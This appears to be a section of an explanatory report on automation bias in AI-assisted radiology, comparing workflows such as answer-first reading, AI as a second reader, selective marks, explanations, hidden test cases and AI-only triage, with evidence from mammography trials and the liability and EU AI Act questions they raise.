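Under the 1998 rule for ImageChecker, readers were to finish their own reading before looking at the software's marks. A stricter version makes them record a decision before they see any of the software's output, then lets them revise that decision. This should prevent anchoring, and it leaves a record of the reader's unaided decision.

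*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing an AI's answers to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside each X-ray. The other eight had to enter their own answers before they could click a button to see the AI's.

| Accuracy | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
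| All findings | 91% | 90% |
| Clearer findings, AI correct | 96% | 94% |
| Clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

(The clearer findings are those on which radiologists seldom disagree.) Answering first seems to have protected radiologists from some wrong advice but reduced the benefit they got from correct advice. On these figures, answering first would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong about 6 percent of the time. However, the groups were too small for the differences in accuracy to be reliable, and the accuracy measure gives equal weight to missed abnormalities and false alarms.

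The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5 percent of those that differed from the AI's. They spent no more time on each X-ray than the other group, but they found the AI less useful.

Trainee radiologists were more willing to change their ratings in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. Ten of them rated mammograms without AI, then changed 9.7 percent of their ratings after seeing its output. Their sensitivity, measured against an expert panel's ratings, rose from 72.0 to 82.3 percent. But wrong advice can also persuade people. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that experts in pathology, the study of tissue samples, abandoned correct first answers because of wrong AI advice at a rate of 7 percent. Time pressure made them rely on the AI more.

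*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial of clinicians diagnosing cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who saw it second scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent without AI. Chance could explain the difference between the two orders. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

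The mammography evidence is also mixed. The students in Kunar's study missed fewer cancers when the marks came after their first answer, but the order made little difference to the six radiologists in Milan. Even when readers must record an answer first, they may take a quicker first look because they know the AI's opinion will follow.

### AI as a separate reader

In a double-reading programme, AI can replace one of the two readers. The human reader decides without seeing the AI's output, and a panel of other readers settles disagreements. The AI cannot influence the human reader's decision, but it can still influence the panel.

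*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared the original two readers with a combination of the first reader and Google's AI system. It used past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up. Pairs of readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases in a study that did not affect anyone's care.

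After arbitration, the two methods performed about equally well. Sensitivity was 49.2 percent with AI and 48.0 percent without, and specificity was 96.8 and 96.5 percent. But before arbitration, AI had flagged many more of the 371 cancers that the original screening missed and doctors diagnosed later, either between screenings or at the next one:

| 371 cancers diagnosed later | Flagged by at least one reader | Recalled after arbitration |
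|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 51 | 21 |
| One human reader and AI | 124 | 31 |

The panels kept 41 percent of the flagged cancers when both readers were human and 25 percent when one was AI. If cancers found at the original screening are also counted, the panels overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly recalled.

Some of those decisions were reasonable. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases. The AI had boxed the wrong place in 36 of these, boxed only the cancer in 24, and added false boxes or missed one of several cancers in the other 24. The panels could also compare many of the mammograms with earlier ones, which the AI did not do. A spot that has not changed in three years looks less worrying, and readers often said the earlier images had changed their decision.

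The panels also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. If they had accepted every AI flag, they would have recalled those 2,307 healthy women as well as the 93 with cancer. Only about 4 percent of these additional recalls would have been for women with cancer, compared with 20 percent of the recalls the panels made with AI. The panels gave up most of the early detection that the AI made possible, but accepting all its flags would have been a poor alternative.

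Arbitration also takes time. The share of cases going to a panel rose from 3.9 to 9.4 percent at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 11.3 to 13.8 percent at the other centre, which arbitrated every recall. Warren's group estimated that total reading time would still fall by 36 and 44 percent, assuming that arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. On that assumption, their counts of readings and arbitrations suggest a saving closer to a third at both centres. The AI could not process 8.7 percent of the original sample, including women with breast implants, so those women would still need two human readers.

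AI can instead be an extra reader alongside two radiologists, as in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. This keeps both radiologists but saves no labour.

### Showing marks only when the AI is confident

If software shows only its highest-confidence marks, readers have fewer false marks to dismiss and more reason to take the rest seriously, but more cancers go unmarked.

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 women have cancer. At a low cut-off, the software marks 45 of the cancers and 1,990 healthy women. At a high cut-off, it marks 35 cancers and 199 healthy women. The share of marked women who have cancer rises from 2 to 15 percent, but the number of unmarked cancers rises from 5 to 15. If readers become 7 percentage points less likely to catch an unmarked cancer, then to find as many cancers as before they must become 0.8 points more likely to catch a marked one at the low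 cut-off, and 3.0 points more likely at the high cut-off. A higher cut-off therefore helps most when readers understand that the lack of a mark is now weaker evidence that a woman is healthy.

The choice of cut-off can influence readers. Fogliato's software flagged any abnormality it scored at 60 percent or more, and the radiologists could see both the score and the flag. Those who saw the AI's answers from the start reported 48 percent of the abnormalities scored just above 60 percent but only 20 percent of those just below. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answers reported 40 and 25 percent. They almost never revised their answers, so their 15-point gap must mostly reflect differences between the abnormalities themselves. The flag therefore probably accounts for about 13 points of the other group's 28-point gap, even though scores of 59 and 61 percent mean nearly the same thing.

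MASAI offered marks only on mammograms with high scores, and PRAIM's safety net showed an alert only for the most suspicious mammograms that a radiologist had already cleared. Both programmes did well overall, but neither compared selective marks with a full set of marks. PRAIM's "normal" label also made it easy to read the labelled mammograms as a batch, and Eisemann and colleagues describe a separate list in the AI viewer that presented them one after another for faster reading. Radiologists found cancer in only about 1 in 7,700 women whose mammograms had this label. Since people miss more targets when targets are rare, such a list may make readers less vigilant even if they don't trust the label.

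Warren's group suggested showing fewer false boxes and giving a confidence value for each box. The cancers that panels wrongly dismissed had an average of 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 for all cancers. False boxes may have distracted the panels, but cancers that are hard to see may also tend to have more of them.

### Explanations and heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's answer. In principle, this lets the reader notice when an answer depends on something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of an X-ray.

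Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether visual explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. In a randomised experiment with written cases, they showed clinicians systematically wrong AI advice. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the advice made diagnoses less accurate, and the explanations did not remove that harm. In Rezazade Mehrizi's mammography experiment, the type of explanation also made no difference to how readily the 92 radiologists followed AI suggestions.

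If the AI mistakes a harmless lump for cancer, its heat map will probably highlight the lump, which is where a radiologist would expect a cancer to be. The map shows which area influenced the answer but gives no sign that the answer is wrong. If the AI misses a cancer, the map may highlight nothing, which adds to the false reassurance.

Warren's group nevertheless recommended better explanations, because panels had dismissed correct flags without seeing why the AI had made them. Explanations might reduce this error even if they don't help readers reject wrong advice. They could also make panels accept more false alarms, so a test would need to count both the correct flags dismissed and the false alarms accepted.

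### Warnings and training

Warnings are the easiest remedy to apply, but there is little evidence that general warnings work. ImageChecker's label warned readers not to dismiss a suspicion because the software had left it unmarked, but some did so anyway. In Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment, what radiologists had been told about AI beforehand made no difference.

Specific information may help second readers more. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was AI or a colleague. All of them had also practised on 10 cases and received a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and typical mistakes, so the experiment cannot show whether this training helped.

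Training with feedback has a better rationale, because readers would learn which kinds of case the AI gets wrong. Warren's group recommended showing readers the AI's predictions alongside the eventual outcomes. A programme could do this with old mammograms from its archive, so readers would not have to wait years to learn of a missed cancer. The training would need to include many cancers that the AI missed as well as false alarms, because readers can learn to dismiss false marks without learning to search when there is no mark. It would take up reading time and need regular updates, since a new version of the software may make different mistakes.

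### Known cases hidden in routine work

A programme could check whether readers are still paying attention by hiding mammograms with known results in their ordinary work. Staff would choose mammograms of past cancers that the AI had left unmarked, remove the women's identifying details and add the images to the worklist. The system would record the reader's decision and remove the case before anyone sent a recall letter. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

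Evans and colleagues showed that known cases can be added to routine breast screening. However, they were studying how the rarity of cancer affects readers, and their readers had no AI. No one has yet shown that the method keeps AI-assisted readers alert.

Measuring one reader's performance would take many inserted cases. If a reader catches about half of the cancers that AI leaves unmarked, 100 such cases would be enough to measure that rate to within about 10 percentage points. Adding them to 5,000 ordinary mammograms a year, of which 25 show cancer, would make cancer about five times as common. That might make the reader more vigilant, but the test would no longer measure ordinary performance.

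*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that radiologists reading a set rich in cancers without AI had much higher sensitivity and much lower specificity than the original screening readers. On the same set, AI support reduced sensitivity by 7 percent and increased specificity by 28 percent, but the size of these changes might differ in a screening clinic. A more practical scheme would give each of 20 readers five hidden cases and combine the results. This could show whether the readers as a group were relying too much on the AI, but not which readers were.

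### Regular work without AI

Regular work without AI is meant to keep doctors from losing their skills. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. There is little evidence on how much unaided practice doctors need.

In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors did almost as many examinations without AI as with it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, frequent practice without AI did not prevent it. The Japanese study, where half of the rooms had no AI, found no decline over three years. Neither study compared these doctors with others who always used AI, so unaided practice may have limited any decline in both.

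Working without AI also deprives patients of any benefit it provides. If a clinic had the 5-percentage-point gain in adenoma detection seen in the Veterans Health Administration study and turned the software off for 200 of 1,000 colonoscopies, it would find adenomas in about 10 fewer patients. Mammography readers could avoid this loss by practising on archived images, which would also give them immediate feedback.

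### Why it can be risky to disagree with AI

These remedies assume readers are free to use their own judgement, but the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to agree with the AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on mock-juror experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University.

In the first experiment, more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or lung cancer and whom the patient's side was suing. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives approximate results for the brain case, and Bettelheim gives the exact figure for the last row:

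| What jurors were told | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and its all-clears are sometimes wrong | 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7 percent of jurors sided against the radiologist when AI had found the cancer. Jurors were less likely to blame the radiologist when they learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong.

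These results suggest how liability could change a reader's threshold for recall by making it legally safer to agree with the AI. Suppose a reader normally recalls women whose chance of cancer is above 4 percent. If the reader's only concern about missing a cancer were losing a lawsuit, increasing the chance of losing from 50 to 73 percent would lower that threshold to about 2.8 percent. The reader would then recall more of the women the AI had flagged, including many healthy ones. When the AI flags nothing, a miss looks no worse to jurors than it would without AI, and perhaps slightly better, so the reader has little legal reason to keep looking.

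Grayson Baird, a co-author, made the same point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." This could change how arbitration works, because Warren's panels improved specificity by overruling thousands of AI flags, and each flag they were wrong to overrule would leave a record of a warning that doctors had rejected. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently keep the AI's findings on patients' images.

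Patients may add to the pressure on radiologists to follow AI warnings. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, an experiment on lung scans, 63 percent of people would follow a radiologist's recommendation made without AI. The share fell to 47.9 percent when the radiologist was less concerned than the AI, but did not fall when the radiologist was more concerned.

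Recording an independent judgement may offer some legal protection. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a second experiment by Bernstein's group, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) did. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and 52.9 percent is close to the figure for a radiologist working without AI in the first experiment. This gives clinics a legal reason to have readers judge scans before seeing the AI's result, although the evidence that doing so improves accuracy is weak.

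Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, surveyed members of the public in the United States and Germany, as well as German doctors, who serve as court-appointed experts there. When AI advice matched standard care, all three groups considered it less reasonable to reject the advice than to accept it. When the advice departed from standard care, both choices seemed about equally reasonable to them. The case concerned a chemotherapy dose, so the study offers little direct evidence about screening. Still, the results suggest that AI advice has the most legal weight when it agrees with standard care.

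Mock jurors may behave differently from real ones, who hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Real cases are also still rare. Richard Anderson, who heads a large malpractice insurer, has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). But doctors may act on the fear of a lawsuit long before courts settle the question.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product harms a patient despite proper use. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the association wants responsibility to fall on manufacturers and on hospitals that require doctors to use a particular product. A law that protected doctors who followed wrong advice, but not those who mistakenly overruled correct advice, would make disagreeing with the AI even riskier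 compared with following it.

### Europe's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and ignore or override it. The article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system.

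Software for reading medical images will generally count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The duty did not yet apply to such software in late 2026. The Act's original timetable set a start date of 2 August 2027 for these devices, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone that by up to a year.

The experiments above suggest that a clinic could train every reader to be aware of automation bias and still have readers who miss cancers because the AI flagged nothing. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of the AI's errors that human overseers must catch, so a clinic would have to measure for itself how many its readers catch, for instance with hidden cases.

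### The case for letting AI read alone

If people often make good AI less accurate, one option is to remove them from some decisions. In Fogliato's experiment, the AI alone was right on 94 percent of findings, while radiologists with its help were right on 90 or 91 percent. In *From Tool to Teammate*, AI alone scored 87 percent, slightly more than clinicians with AI, though the difference could be due to chance.

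In screening, the best cases to leave to AI are mammograms it rates as very unlikely to show cancer. Among the 154,891 women in PRAIM's AI group whose mammograms the AI tagged "normal", radiologists recalled about 1,900 and found 20 cancers. At 16 seconds per reading and two readings per woman, radiologists would spend nearly 70 hours reading for each cancer found. Leaving these mammograms to the AI would spare nearly all of the 1,900 women an unnecessary recall and free radiologists for harder cases, but the 20 cancers would be missed.

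*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that estimated the effect of sending only the riskiest of 30,724 examinations to a radiologist. Human reading would fall by about 70 percent, and the programme would miss 2.7 percent of the cancers that screening had found. Most women would have no human reader, since going from two readers per woman to one would reduce reading by only half. The estimate comes from past examinations, so it cannot show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the high-risk ones. They might do better because cancer would be less rare.

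Removing people from high-risk cases is harder to justify. Warren's panels dismissed some cancers, but they also raised specificity from 88.2 percent before arbitration to 96.8 percent. Without the panels, many more healthy women would have had to return for tests, because a recall by either the AI or the first reader would have been enough to bring them back.

The main objection is that someone must catch the AI's failures. In Warren's study, the AI's sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower than the human second reader's on images from Siemens machines, which supplied only 0.9 percent of the AI's training images. That comparison was based on just 35 cancers. Warren's group also cites evidence that a software update to an X-ray machine changed an AI system's performance. Such a fault could affect thousands of women before missed cancers caused symptoms.

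But a reader who checks one mammogram at a time may not notice such a fault either, especially if the absence of an AI flag is reassuring. Monitoring the system as a whole would catch some faults sooner. If software normally flags 100 of every 1,000 women and suddenly flags only 50, the change is too large to be chance, and staff can investigate before anyone knows which women have cancer.

Other failures would not change the number of flags. To detect them, a programme could have people read a random sample of the mammograms that AI had cleared, without telling them the AI's result. At the rate found in PRAIM's control group, 10,000 of these readings would find only about two cancers, so even a doubling of the AI's misses could be mistaken for chance. The programme would also need to track interval cancers, which take a year or more to appear.

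Legal responsibility would change too. In an Alabama lawsuit over a heart-screening tool, the software's developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim. That defence would make little sense if no doctor made a decision. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill under which American states could license companies to diagnose patients with AI without a human supervising each case. A licensed company would have a provider's relationship with the patient, as a doctor does. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither state passed one.
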